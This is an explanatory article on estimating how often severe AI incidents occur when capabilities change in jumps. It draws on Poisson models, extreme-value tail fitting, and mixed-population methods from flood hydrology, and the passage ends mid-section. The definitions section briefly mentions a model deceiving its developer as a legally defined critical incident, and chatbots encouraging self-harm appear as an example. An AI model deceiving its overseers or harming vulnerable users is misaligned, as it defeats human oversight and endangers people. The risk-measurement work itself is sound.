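# Estimating how often severe AI incidents occur when AI capabilities change in jumps

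## What is being estimated, and how can a record mix different regimes?

A severe AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm above a stated threshold, such as a death or a billion dollars of damage. Such events are rare, so any estimate of how many to expect next year has to rely on a short list of past ones, drawn from years in which AI systems changed a great deal. Flood hydrologists have faced the same problem for decades, and many of the methods in use come from them. They estimate the yearly chance of a dangerous flow from records that mix snowmelt floods with hurricane floods and span years before and after dams were built.

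Incident rates are particularly hard to estimate for AI because its capabilities can jump. A capability jump is an increase in what deployed AI can do that is large enough to make earlier incident rates an unreliable guide. After a jump, older incidents may reflect conditions that no longer exist, and there are too few newer ones to support firm conclusions.

### What goes into the count

The number of severe incidents counted depends heavily on the threshold used. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under California's SB 53, a "critical safety incident" can include a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm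 has occurred yet. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. The same year could therefore have many incidents under the European definition and none under the early New York one.

The estimated frequency also depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of a model counts once or many times. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (2017) offers a workable convention from security practice, which is to set a loss threshold, count the events above it, and merge events that share a single cause into one event with their combined loss. Events are merged because the usual model of rare events assumes that they are independent.

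### Exposure, rate and frequency

A count means little without the amount of activity behind it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It might be miles driven, queries answered or hours of work by AI agents. The rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, and the frequency is the expected number per year:

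frequency = rate × yearly exposure

The calculation is simple for nuclear power because reactors are easy to count. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, put the rate from 1990 to 2011 at 0.0034 events per reactor-year. Multiplied by the number of working reactors, that came to about 1.3 events a year worldwide. Driverless miles are nearly as easy to count, and Waymo reports over 270 million of them up to the end of June 2026. For language models, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by failure probability, and the result again depends heavily on the definition of failure. In those tests, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its replies and Gemma produced essentially none, so counting gibberish as a failure raises the expected total for GPT-OSS but barely changes it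 for Gemma.

Rate and frequency can move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The bad conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while exposure, the total number of these support-seeking conversations, rose from 4 million to 12 million. Frequency therefore rose by two thirds while the rate fell from 60% to about 33%. A bad reply is not in itself a severe incident, and the figures are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's ChatGPT data to every other chatbot. The harm figures are uncertain by about a factor of two and the exposure figures by somewhat less. Given that uncertainty, the researchers' model put only 59% weight on the rate having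 fallen while exposure rose.

Engineers often express frequency as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size, which equals one divided by their yearly probability. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year. It can happen two years in a row, as the US Geological Survey's explainer *100 year flood* points out, because one flood doesn't lower the chance of the next. The chance of at least one in thirty years is about 26%.

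### The Poisson model

The standard model for counts of rare events is the Poisson process. It assumes that events occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. If λ is the expected number of events in a year, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With k = 0 this reduces to e^(−λ), the chance of a year with no events, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−λ). *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) defends the Poisson model for software accidents by arguing that, with some exceptions, one accident does not affect the timing or severity of another. This assumption is less plausible for AI, where many copies of one model share its flaws, which is a good reason to merge incidents with a common cause before counting. A common alternative is the negative binomial distribution, which lets counts vary more than a Poisson process does.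 *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* found that it fit the yearly variation in nuclear accidents somewhat better, but kept the Poisson model for simplicity.

If n events occur over a total exposure E, the natural estimate of the rate is n/E, and its reliability depends almost entirely on n. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate at which n or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which n or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. When n is small, the interval is very wide and extends much further above the estimate than below it.

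When no events have occurred, the estimate n/E is zero, which should not be taken at face value. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the classic warning on this point to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule of three instead gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no events over exposure E is e^(−rE). That chance falls to 5% when rE = ln 20, or about 3.0, so any rate above 3/E would have produced at least one event with a probability of at least 95%. For other confidence levels, ln(1/α) replaces the 3, where α is the accepted chance of error. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, cites a bound of this form for systems whose components have passed every test.

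The rule explains a well-known figure about self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by 275 million miles gives that rate.

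The 3/E limit is an upper bound and a poor best guess. Drug regulators require this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make such side effects look more common than they are.

### How often, and how bad

Incidents differ in size, so an estimate of severe ones has two parts:

frequency of events above size x = frequency of all recorded events × share of them that exceed x

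*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) bases its estimates on a product of this kind. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply the same structure to AI catastrophes using the compound Poisson model, in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss drawn from a separate severity distribution. They warn that this distribution may change over time, because the worst events may get worse or events just short of the worst may become more likely.

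A capability jump can therefore change the number of incidents, the share that are severe, or both. Suppose that a record gains ten incidents a year and one in twenty is severe, which makes 0.5 severe incidents a year. If the jump doubles the number of incidents of every size, the frequency of severe ones rises to 1 a year. If the number stays at ten but the severe share doubles to one in ten, the frequency also rises to 1, and if both double it rises to 2. An analyst would notice a doubling of total incidents fairly soon, but a change in the share alone leaves the total the same and shows up only in a handful of large events. For sizes beyond almost anything on record, even the share has to be estimated from a model fitted to the severity tail, the part of the distribution that describes the largest events.

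The recorded frequency of incidents also depends on which ones get reported. Banks often record only losses above some level, and *Computing Tails of Compound Distributions Using Direct Numerical Integration* (2009) describes the usual correction, which is to divide the observed frequency by the share of losses above that level. If reporters start to notice smaller AI incidents, the recorded frequency rises even if the systems behave as they did before.

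### Three ways to mix a record

A regime is a set of conditions under which the incident rate and the distribution of severity stay roughly constant. Most long records contain more than one regime, and the correct calculation depends on how they are combined.

Many rivers flood from more than one cause. In California's Sierra Nevada, rain brings floods mainly from November to March and snowmelt from April to July. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the US federal guidance known as Bulletin 17C, says that fitting a separate curve to each cause and then combining the curves may be more reliable. A year has no flood above x only if no cause produces one, so for independent causes the probabilities of no such flood multiply, as they do in the model in *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models* (Fischer,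 2021). If floods above x from two causes follow Poisson processes with annual frequencies λ₁ and λ₂, the frequencies add, because e^(−λ₁) × e^(−λ₂) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)).

Fitting a separate curve to each regime changes the estimate for some records but not others. In *Flow Frequency Mixed-Population Analysis*, Christensen and Hayes describe two rivers they studied for the US Army Corps of Engineers. On the Elkhorn in Nebraska, a single curve could not realistically fit the record once it included the extraordinary rain-on-snow flood of March 2019, and separate curves for rainfall and snowmelt fit better. On the Yellowstone at Glendive, Montana, the two methods gave nearly the same result, even though the town has a long history of ice-jam floods. Ice jams there raise the water level without much flow, and the curves were based on flow.

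A new dam or suburb upstream ends one regime and starts another, so the new flood frequency replaces the old one rather than adding to it. England and colleagues therefore want the analysis to use only records from relatively constant watershed conditions. They acknowledge that hydrologists sometimes adjust older flows to present conditions, but they did not evaluate any method for doing so.

When nobody has labelled the events, the analyst has to infer the regimes from the numbers. *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021) compared models for the Pueblo Dam in Colorado by how well they fitted the yearly peak flows, allowing for overfitting, and found signs of a mixture. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly treat AI incidents as a noisy signal of hidden phases. They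 judged such models inadequate by themselves and left the final judgment to experts. England and colleagues are stricter, telling the analyst to treat the record as one population unless an objective and hydrologically meaningful criterion separates the floods.

AI incident records combine separate causes that act side by side, such as voice-clone fraud, car crashes and harmful chatbot replies. They also span regimes that change with each new model, sometimes within months. For their chatbot estimate, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in about 60% of the relevant conversations up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These shares come from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, so they may well overstate the level in ordinary use. The average for 2025, about 33%, does not match the rate in any month.

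Even those dates do not divide the record cleanly, since users could choose a model other than the default. Old and new models are in use together, so the record mixes incidents from both regimes until users have switched. If a report names a product but not the version, readers cannot tell which model was involved, and the report's date is a poor guide. In the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the mean reporting delay was 170 days, so an incident that surfaces three months after a jump may easily have happened before it. The public AI incident databases rely largely on news reports, so their counts also change with media attention.

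### Two estimators and a worked example

The single-population estimator treats every recorded event as the output of one process. Christensen and Hayes describe it as the state of practice for floods. The separate-population estimator fits each regime or cause on its own, then combines the results. It adds the frequencies of causes that coexist, but if one regime has fully replaced another, it keeps only the estimate for the current one.

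In an invented record with constant exposure, four severe incidents occurred in the nine years before a capability jump and two in the year after it. At the jump, new systems replaced the old ones for all activity.

| Estimator | Data used | Incidents per year | 95% interval | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-population | 6 incidents in 10 years | 0.6 | about 0.2 to 1.3 | 45% |
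| Separate, new regime only | 2 incidents in 1 year | 2 | about 0.2 to 7.2 | 86% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−0.6) in the first row and 1 − e^(−2) in the second. An insurer or regulator would act differently on a 45% chance than on an 86% chance, yet both figures come from the same six events. Both are uncertain: applying the same formula to the ends of each interval gives a range of about 20% to 73% for the single-population chance and about 22% to almost 100% for the separate one. Nearly all of the first range lies inside the second. The single-population estimate is more precise because it includes nine years of data that may no longer apply. The separate estimate leaves those years out and so rests on only two events.

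This example depends heavily on the assumption that exposure is constant. If use of the systems had instead quadrupled at the jump and stayed there, the two new incidents would amount to 0.5 per year's worth of activity at the old level, against 0.44 before, so there would be little sign that the rate had changed. The single-population estimator, applied to the rate per unit of activity and then multiplied by the new exposure, would give about 1.8 incidents a year, close to the separate estimate of 2.

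## How is the frequency of events larger than almost any on record estimated?

Six severe incidents in ten years are enough to estimate a rough rate for incidents of that size. The rate of incidents a hundred times worse can't be estimated by counting, because there may have been none. Statisticians instead measure how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and assume that the pattern continues beyond the largest event on record. They also assume that the whole record comes from a single regime.

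### Fitting the tail

The analyst chooses a threshold u that only large events exceed, and divides the number of these events, known as exceedances, by the years on record to get their yearly frequency. The analyst then fits a curve to their sizes and uses it to estimate P(X > x | X > u), the share of exceedances whose size X would be larger than x. Multiplying this share by the yearly frequency of exceedances gives the yearly frequency of events larger than x.

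The simplest curve is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law:

P(X > x, given X > u) = (x/u)^(−α)

Here α is the tail index. Multiplying the size by ten always divides the frequency by 10^α, so an event ten times larger is ten times rarer if α is 1 and a hundred times rarer if α is 2. To estimate α, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of x/u for each exceedance, averages them and divides 1 by the average.

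The generalised Pareto distribution has a second parameter:

P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The curve's scale is σ and its shape is ξ. The case for using it is theoretical. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold u roughly follow this curve, whatever distribution the events came from (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*). If ξ is positive, the far tail falls like a Pareto tail with ξ = 1/α, and if σ also equals ξu, the curve is exactly a Pareto tail. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and very large events are much rarer. If ξ is negative, no event can be larger than u − σ/ξ.

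Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard apply these steps to terrorist attacks in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. Between 1968 and 2007, 994 attacks killed at least ten people each, or about 25 attacks a year. The tail index was about 1.4. (The paper gives 2.4, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one more than the tail index.) The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people by the paper's count, about 275 times the ten-death threshold. Since 275^(−1.4) is about 0.00038, the expected number of attacks at least that large in the 40 years is 994 × 0.00038, or 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%, and the return period is about 105 years.

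For events this large, a small error in α changes the estimated chance a great deal. The paper gives an uncertainty of 0.1 on the exponent. With a tail index of 1.3 the chance rises to 49%, and with 1.5 it falls to 20%.

### Where does the tail begin?

*Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) describes a trade-off in choosing the threshold. A threshold that is too low biases the fit, because ordinary events then help determine the shape of the tail, while one that is too high leaves few events and makes the estimate less certain.

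The terrorism data show the bias. With the same index but a threshold of one death, the estimated chance of an attack as large as the one on New York, which killed 2,749 people, is 18% rather than 32%. That curve implies that 4% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, but 7.5% did, and the underestimate carries through to attacks as large as New York's.

Raising the threshold leaves fewer events above it, which makes the estimate of α less precise. If the tail is Pareto, the standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, or about 3% of α with 994 exceedances and 22% with 20. Belzile and Davison treat about 20 exceedances as the practical minimum.

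A review of more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold found none entirely satisfactory. In most data there is no clear boundary between ordinary and extreme events, so there is no correct threshold to find. One common check uses the fact that if either Pareto curve holds above u, it also holds above every higher threshold with the same ξ or α. The analyst refits the curve at a series of rising thresholds and looks for the point above which the estimate of ξ or α stays roughly constant. That point is hard to identify because each fit reuses most of the same events and the estimates become noisier as the threshold rises.

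How much the choice of threshold matters depends partly on the curve. Belzile and Davison applied most of the methods to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. With the generalised Pareto curve, the selected thresholds ranged from about 14 to 53 mm a day, but the estimates of the 100-year rainfall all fell between 108 and 125 mm. Methods built for Pareto-type tails gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm, but rainfall has a fairly light tail, with ξ around 0.1 in many of the fits, so a pure Pareto curve was likely to fit poorly. The generalised Pareto estimates may be less stable for deaths or financial losses. A tail index of 1.4 means that ξ is about 0.7, and in Belzile and Davison's simulations the usual way of fitting the generalised Pareto became less accurate once ξ reached 0.5.

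### An attack the size of 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard asked whether the record of deadly attacks gave reason to expect one as large as the attack on New York. Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks. They removed the New York attack before fitting a model to the data. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

To account for uncertainty, they used a bootstrap, a method that treats the record as one of many that might have occurred. They drew a new set of attacks at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, refitted the tail, and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. They did this 10,000 times for each model and averaged the results. In one version they also let the threshold vary, so that the estimate included uncertainty about where the tail begins.

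They compared the power law with two curves that eventually fall faster, the log-normal and the stretched exponential. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. A stretched exponential falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential. Statistical tests did not show which of the three fit best, so the researchers reported results from all three. They then forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021 under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks a year.

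| Tail model | Chance in 1968–2007 (90% interval) | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Power law, threshold varies | 35% (18–67%) | no forecast | no forecast | no forecast |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

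The paper's headline range of 11–35% comes from the central estimates in the second column. The intervals around them run from 6% to 67%, and a second terrorism database gave a central estimate of 53%. The data therefore provide much stronger support for the conclusion that the attack was not a statistical outlier than for any particular probability.

Clauset and Woodard's forecasts vary the number of attacks but keep the severity distribution fixed, because only the number had clearly changed. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people showed no clear trend and averaged about 8%. Clauset and Woodard accept that no process of this kind stays constant over very long periods, and suggest that methods for data whose patterns change over time could improve the forecasts.

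They also checked for change over time by using only attacks from before 1998, and got a chance of 48%, with an interval that overlaps the earlier ones. But the database covered mainly international attacks before 1998 and added domestic ones only afterwards. The older data have a heavier tail, with an index of about 0.9, so the change in coverage could be hiding a change in terrorism itself. According to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), some respondents in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, which published the paper, challenged its treatment of attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

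### Does a power law overstate the largest risks?

The New York attack was less than six times larger than the next largest in the database, yet the tail models' estimates of the probability of an attack that large differed by a factor of three. The gap grows quickly for even larger attacks.

Critics of the power law argue that it exaggerates the risk of the largest events. Deaths in a war cannot exceed the world's population, but a Pareto curve gives some probability to any number. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) similarly argues that power laws for natural hazards typically hold only over a limited range, partly because the size of the system limits the largest events. Critics add that recorded tails often bend downwards at the top, and that a generalised Pareto curve can fit this bend because ξ can be negative.

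A generalised Pareto curve is more flexible than a power law, and its tail can be thinner or heavier depending on the record used. An Effective Altruism Forum analysis of war deaths from 1816 to 2014 fitted both. The power law put the chance of a war causing human extinction at about 0.012% a year, while the generalised Pareto put it at zero because the fitted curve had an upper limit short of extinction. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, by the same author, repeated the exercise with deaths from 1400 to 2000 and found the reverse. Fitted to the worst tenth of years, the power law gave a chance of effectively zero and the generalised Pareto gave 0.035% a year.

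The generalised Pareto's flexibility also makes its estimates less precise. Suppose that an analyst has 30 exceedances and the true ξ is 0.7. The large-sample formulas in Belzile and Davison's review give a 95% interval for ξ of about 0.45 to 0.95 if the analyst assumes a pure Pareto tail, and about 0.1 to 1.3 if the analyst uses the generalised Pareto. The wider interval includes both nearly exponential tails and tails with no finite mean.

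The forum author eventually relied mainly on power laws fitted to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. The fit to the worst 48% of years gave an extinction risk of roughly 0.012% a year, while the fit to the worst 32 years gave about 9 in a trillion a year, more than ten million times lower. This is good evidence that no single power law describes the whole range, because one that did would have the same index above every threshold.

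It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The worst years in the data fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, and the author attributes them to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. The 32 years therefore probably amount to little more than one independent event. The figures for that war are also largely guesswork, because the author multiplied the recorded deaths from those years by 11 or 12 to allow for missing records, using rough guesses from the compiler of the data. Without the correction, the worst years fall in the two world wars.

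Statistical tests seldom show which curve is right either. *One law to rule them all?* describes a wider set of tests by the statistician Cosma Shalizi and co-authors on data that other researchers had said followed power laws. They could reject the power law outright in seven cases and the log-normal in only one. Word frequencies were the only case in which the power law fitted well and no alternative was plausible. Clauset and Woodard warn against treating slight bends at the top of their plot as evidence for or against any of their models.

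The critics are right that a power law for deaths must fail somewhere below the world's population, but this doesn't show where it starts to fail. For an event a few times larger than anything on record, an analyst can fit several plausible curves and report the range. Extinction is about a hundred times worse than the worst year in the corrected war data, so the estimate depends largely on which curve the analyst assumes.

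### Learning about catastrophes from small cyber incidents

When huge events are scarce, researchers can also study smaller ones that may come from the same process. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, where a "cat" is a cyber catastrophe costing at least a billion dollars and a "kitten" is a smaller event with more than one victim. They used a Google language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 kittens, along with four known catastrophes. They measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims, adjusted for the total number of claims that year.

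A power law with an exponent of 1.74 passed the researchers' test of fit. As in the terrorism paper, this exponent belongs to the density, so the tail index is 0.74. An event ten times larger is therefore 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times rarer. One of the paper's equations contains 10^(−1.74), which would make it 55 times rarer, but the answer given there, 0.18, is 10^(−0.74). A log-normal curve and a power law with a cutoff fitted slightly but not significantly better. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

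Their largest event was the breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit. They estimated that an event of that size occurs every 4 years on average, one ten times larger every 28 years, and one a hundred times larger every 206 years. The standard deviation of the last figure across their bootstrap fits was 621 years, three times the estimate. The 206-year figure may also understate the expected frequency, because they averaged the return periods from thousands of fits, and a few fits with thin tails can produce enormous return periods that pull the average up. Multiplying 4.2 years by the factor of 5.5 twice, once for each tenfold increase in size, gives about 127 years.

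The historical record offers a partial check. A separate catalogue lists nine events between 1998 and 2026 that were at least ten times as costly as MOVEit, assuming MOVEit cost $1 billion. That is one every three years rather than one every 28. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the catalogue's losses date from 1998 to 2004, and that victim counts do not translate exactly into dollars. The first point may well be right, but it implies that the frequency of large events has changed before, and claims from five recent years cannot show whether it will change again.

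### When the average loss is infinite

The mean of a Pareto distribution is αu/(α − 1) when the tail index α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. With an index of 0.74, each tenfold increase in size makes events only 5.5 times rarer, so each step adds about 1.8 times as much to the average as the one before, and the total grows without limit. With the terrorism index of 1.4, events become 25 times rarer at each step, so each step adds only 0.4 times as much as the one before, and the total converges.

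The frequency of events above a given size is finite for any positive α, so it can be estimated even when the mean is infinite. An infinite mean is a problem for estimating expected losses, which insurers need to set premiums. Averaging more years of data does not help because the standard laws of large numbers assume a finite mean, as Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*.

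The cyber result resembles earlier findings. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites studies that put the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, and one that put the index for some catastrophic wind losses at around 0.7. It adds that no one can be certain that real data came from a distribution with an infinite mean. The kitten study calls for further caution because its index of 0.74 describes the number of victims, not losses. If losses grow in proportion to the number of victims raised to the power b, the tail index for losses is 0.74/b. If b is 0.7, the loss per victim falls as events get larger, and the index for losses is about 1.06, which is above 1, so the mean is finite.

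Real losses also have a ceiling, even if nobody knows exactly where it is. If α is below 1 and every loss that would exceed a cap H counts as H, the mean is

u + u × ((H/u)^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

For α = 0.74, a cap at 1,000 times the threshold u gives a mean of about 20u, and a cap at a million times u gives about 137u. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends heavily on the cap, and the recorded events provide little evidence of where the cap should be.

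War deaths cannot exceed the world's population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) examines 565 conflicts since the year 1, whose death tolls have a tail so heavy that the mean at first looks infinite. It transforms the death tolls so that their upper limit becomes infinite, fits the tail on that scale, and then converts back to get what it calls the "shadow" mean. In such cases the average of past events can be far too low, because the largest possible events contribute much of the true mean and most records contain none of them. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that the observed average for violent conflict severely understates the true one.

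## What goes wrong when several populations are fitted as one?

Many flood records violate the single-regime assumption behind the usual tail fits, because rain, melting snow, ice jams and hurricanes can all flood the same river. A single curve fitted to such a record usually describes ordinary floods well, since there are many of them. It may describe the largest floods badly, because these can come from a cause with too few recorded events to affect the curve much.

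### Fitting each cause separately

The separate-population estimator avoids this problem, but the analyst first has to sort the floods by cause, using evidence other than their size. If the analyst labelled the biggest floods as a separate type, that type would appear dangerous whatever had caused them. Hirschboeck (1987), in *Hydroclimatically-Defined Mixed Distributions in Partial Duration Flood Series*, used daily weather maps and rainfall records to assign each of 2,820 floods in the Gila River basin in Arizona to a category such as a front, a tropical storm or snowmelt.

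Simple rules can automate much of this work. In *Addressing Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analyses*, Breverman, Bartles and colleagues classified floods on the Lehigh River in Pennsylvania by cause. They attributed a flood to a tropical cyclone if one had passed within 250 km in the preceding days, and to rain on snow if the snowpack had lost more than 10 mm of water. They counted the rest as ordinary rainfall floods. Compared with published storm reports, the rules identified every cyclone flood correctly, but the numbers of rainfall and rain-on-snow floods differed somewhat.

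Sorting floods by season, using their calendar dates, takes less work but is less accurate, and Bulletin 17C discourages it. Christensen and Hayes used this method for the Elkhorn River in Nebraska because investigating each flood at every gauge would have taken too much time and money. They counted floods from January to March as snowmelt, including rain on snow, and all others as rainfall. When they checked 14 February and March floods at one gauge, two turned out to be rainfall floods. That error rate may do little harm in a group of fifty floods, but in a group of five, a single misplaced flood can change the whole curve.

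Sorting floods by cause also leaves gaps in the data. A standard flood record keeps only the highest flow of each year, so if a hurricane caused that flow, the record has no snowmelt flood for that year. Christensen and Hayes filled most of these gaps from daily and 15-minute flow readings.

The analyst can then combine the curves. Let F₁(x) be the probability that the largest flood of type 1 in a year is no larger than x, and define F₂(x) and F₃(x) in the same way. For independent types, the probabilities multiply:

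F(x) = F₁(x) × F₂(x) × F₃(x)

If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the yearly chances that each type exceeds x, the chance that at least one does is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of a rainfall flood above a levee and a 0.8% chance of a snowmelt flood above it. The combined chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.992, or 1.79%, which is a return period of 56 years. The return periods for rainfall and snowmelt alone are 100 and 125 years.

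The result depends only moderately on the assumption that the two kinds of flood are independent. If the snowmelt flood came only in years that also had the rainfall flood, the combined chance would be 1%, and if the two never came in the same year, it would be 1.8%. Laaha, Laimighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Process Heterogeneity in Environmental Statistics*, discuss a similar rule for droughts, where summer and winter low flows are unlikely to be completely independent. Allowing for the dependence corrected a bias in the estimates for moderate droughts but made little difference for the most severe ones.

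The product rule requires the largest flood of every type in every year. If the analyst has only one peak per year and sorts those peaks by type, the correct calculation is a weighted average of the types' distributions, with each type weighted by its share of the years. *Accounting for mixed populations in flood frequency analysis* (Barth, Villarini and White, 2019) uses a weighted method. Suppose two types each account for half of the yearly peaks, and 2% of the first type's peaks and 1% of the second's exceed x. The chance that a year's peak exceeds x is then 1.5%. Multiplying the two distributions would give 2.98%, almost twice the correct figure, because it treats each type as if it produced a peak every year.

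### How a rare type can dominate the largest events

An invented example shows how far wrong a single curve can go. Type A produces 10 events a year above size 1 and has a tail index of 2. Type B produces only 0.1 a year above size 1, but its tail index is 0.5. The yearly frequencies of events above size x are

type A: 10 × x^(−2)

type B: 0.1 × x^(−0.5)

At size 1, type B is a hundred times rarer than type A. Its frequency falls much more slowly as size increases, and the two types are equally frequent at size x = 21.5, where x^1.5 = 100. Most events larger than that are type B.

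An analyst who doesn't know there are two types might fit one Pareto curve to all the events. The average logarithm of event size is 0.5 for type A and 2 for type B. Since type A makes up 10 of every 10.1 events, the overall average is (10 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2)/10.1, or about 0.515. The fitted index is 1 divided by this average, or about 1.94, which is close to type A's index of 2.

| Size x | Type A, events a year above x | Type B | True total | Single Pareto fit |
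|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.058 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 21.5 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.000015 |

The single curve is accurate up to about size 10, where most of the data lie. At size 100 it gives a return period of about 760 years, but the true figure is 91 years. At size 1,000 it underestimates the frequency by a factor of about 200.

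A short record would give little warning of this. Ten years would contain about 101 events, of which one on average would be type B. The record would have a 37% chance of containing no type B event and a 90% chance of containing no event above size 100.

Raising the threshold until type B dominates would solve the problem in principle, but collecting enough data would take centuries. Events above size 21.5 occur 0.043 times a year, so it would take about 460 years to collect the 20 exceedances that Belzile and Davison treat as the practical minimum.

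*Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (Panov and Morozova, 2021) studies a related problem, in which a small share of events comes from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest from a thin-tailed one. If the share is fixed, the heavy-tailed events determine how the maximum behaves once the record is long enough. If the share shrinks fast enough as the record grows that the expected number of heavy-tailed events stays below some fixed level, the maximum behaves as if there were none. In the invented example, the chance that the largest event on record is type B also depends on the length of the record, rising from about 25% after ten years to 78% after a hundred and over 99% after a thousand.

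Fitting the types separately works much better if there are enough type B events. A century of data would contain about ten, which would give a standard error of about 0.16 on the index of 0.5. Moving the index by one standard error in either direction puts the frequency of type B events above size 100 between 0.005 and 0.021 a year. Even the lower end of that range is almost four times the single curve's estimate for both types together. A decade of data would contain about one type B event, far too few to fit a curve.

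The Lehigh River comes close to this situation. At all but one of the gauges, tropical cyclones caused fewer than ten floods on record, yet those few floods determine the estimated size of the 50- to 100-year floods. Breverman and colleagues had too few cyclone floods to fit a curve, so they estimated probabilities from rank alone, giving the largest flood in N years a yearly probability of 1/(N + 1). They suspect this method makes the largest cyclone floods look too common. In an 80-year record, the largest flood gets a probability of 1 in 81, but if another 200 years passed without a bigger one, the same flood would get 1 in 281.

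The separate estimates for the 50- to 100-year floods differed from the single curve's by 9% to 85% and were generally higher. Some of the difference may arise because the single curve also used historical floods from before regular measurements began, while the separate curves for rainfall and rain on snow did not.

Murphy (2001), in *Evaluation of mixed-population flood-frequency analysis*, found a similar problem in a record of ordinary floods, tropical-cyclone floods and floods released by ice jams. Single curves underestimated the cyclone floods at Massachusetts gauges with little data.

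The type that dominates the largest floods need not be rare. Laaha and colleagues sorted 216 floods on the River Teme in Britain by cause. Short, intense rain caused 97 of them and broader weather systems caused 61, but the most extreme floods to plan for come from the broader systems.

AI incidents could follow the same pattern. Suppose a record contains thousands of small frauds and a handful of incidents in which AI agents damaged shared infrastructure. The frauds would largely determine the index of a single curve fitted to the whole record, even if the infrastructure incidents had a much heavier tail. A capability jump makes this more likely because it can create a new type of incident with very few events on record at first.

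### How much do the estimates change on real rivers?

The largest comparison, by Yu, Wright and Davenport (2022) in *Diverse Physical Processes Drive Upper-Tail Flood Quantiles in the US Mountain West*, covers 308 watersheds in the mountainous western United States. The researchers sorted floods from 1980 to 2020 by cause into rainfall, snowmelt and rain on snow. In 281 of the watersheds, at least two types had enough floods to fit. The researchers fitted a generalised Pareto curve to each type, combined the curves with the product rule, and compared the result with a single curve fitted to the largest floods of any type.

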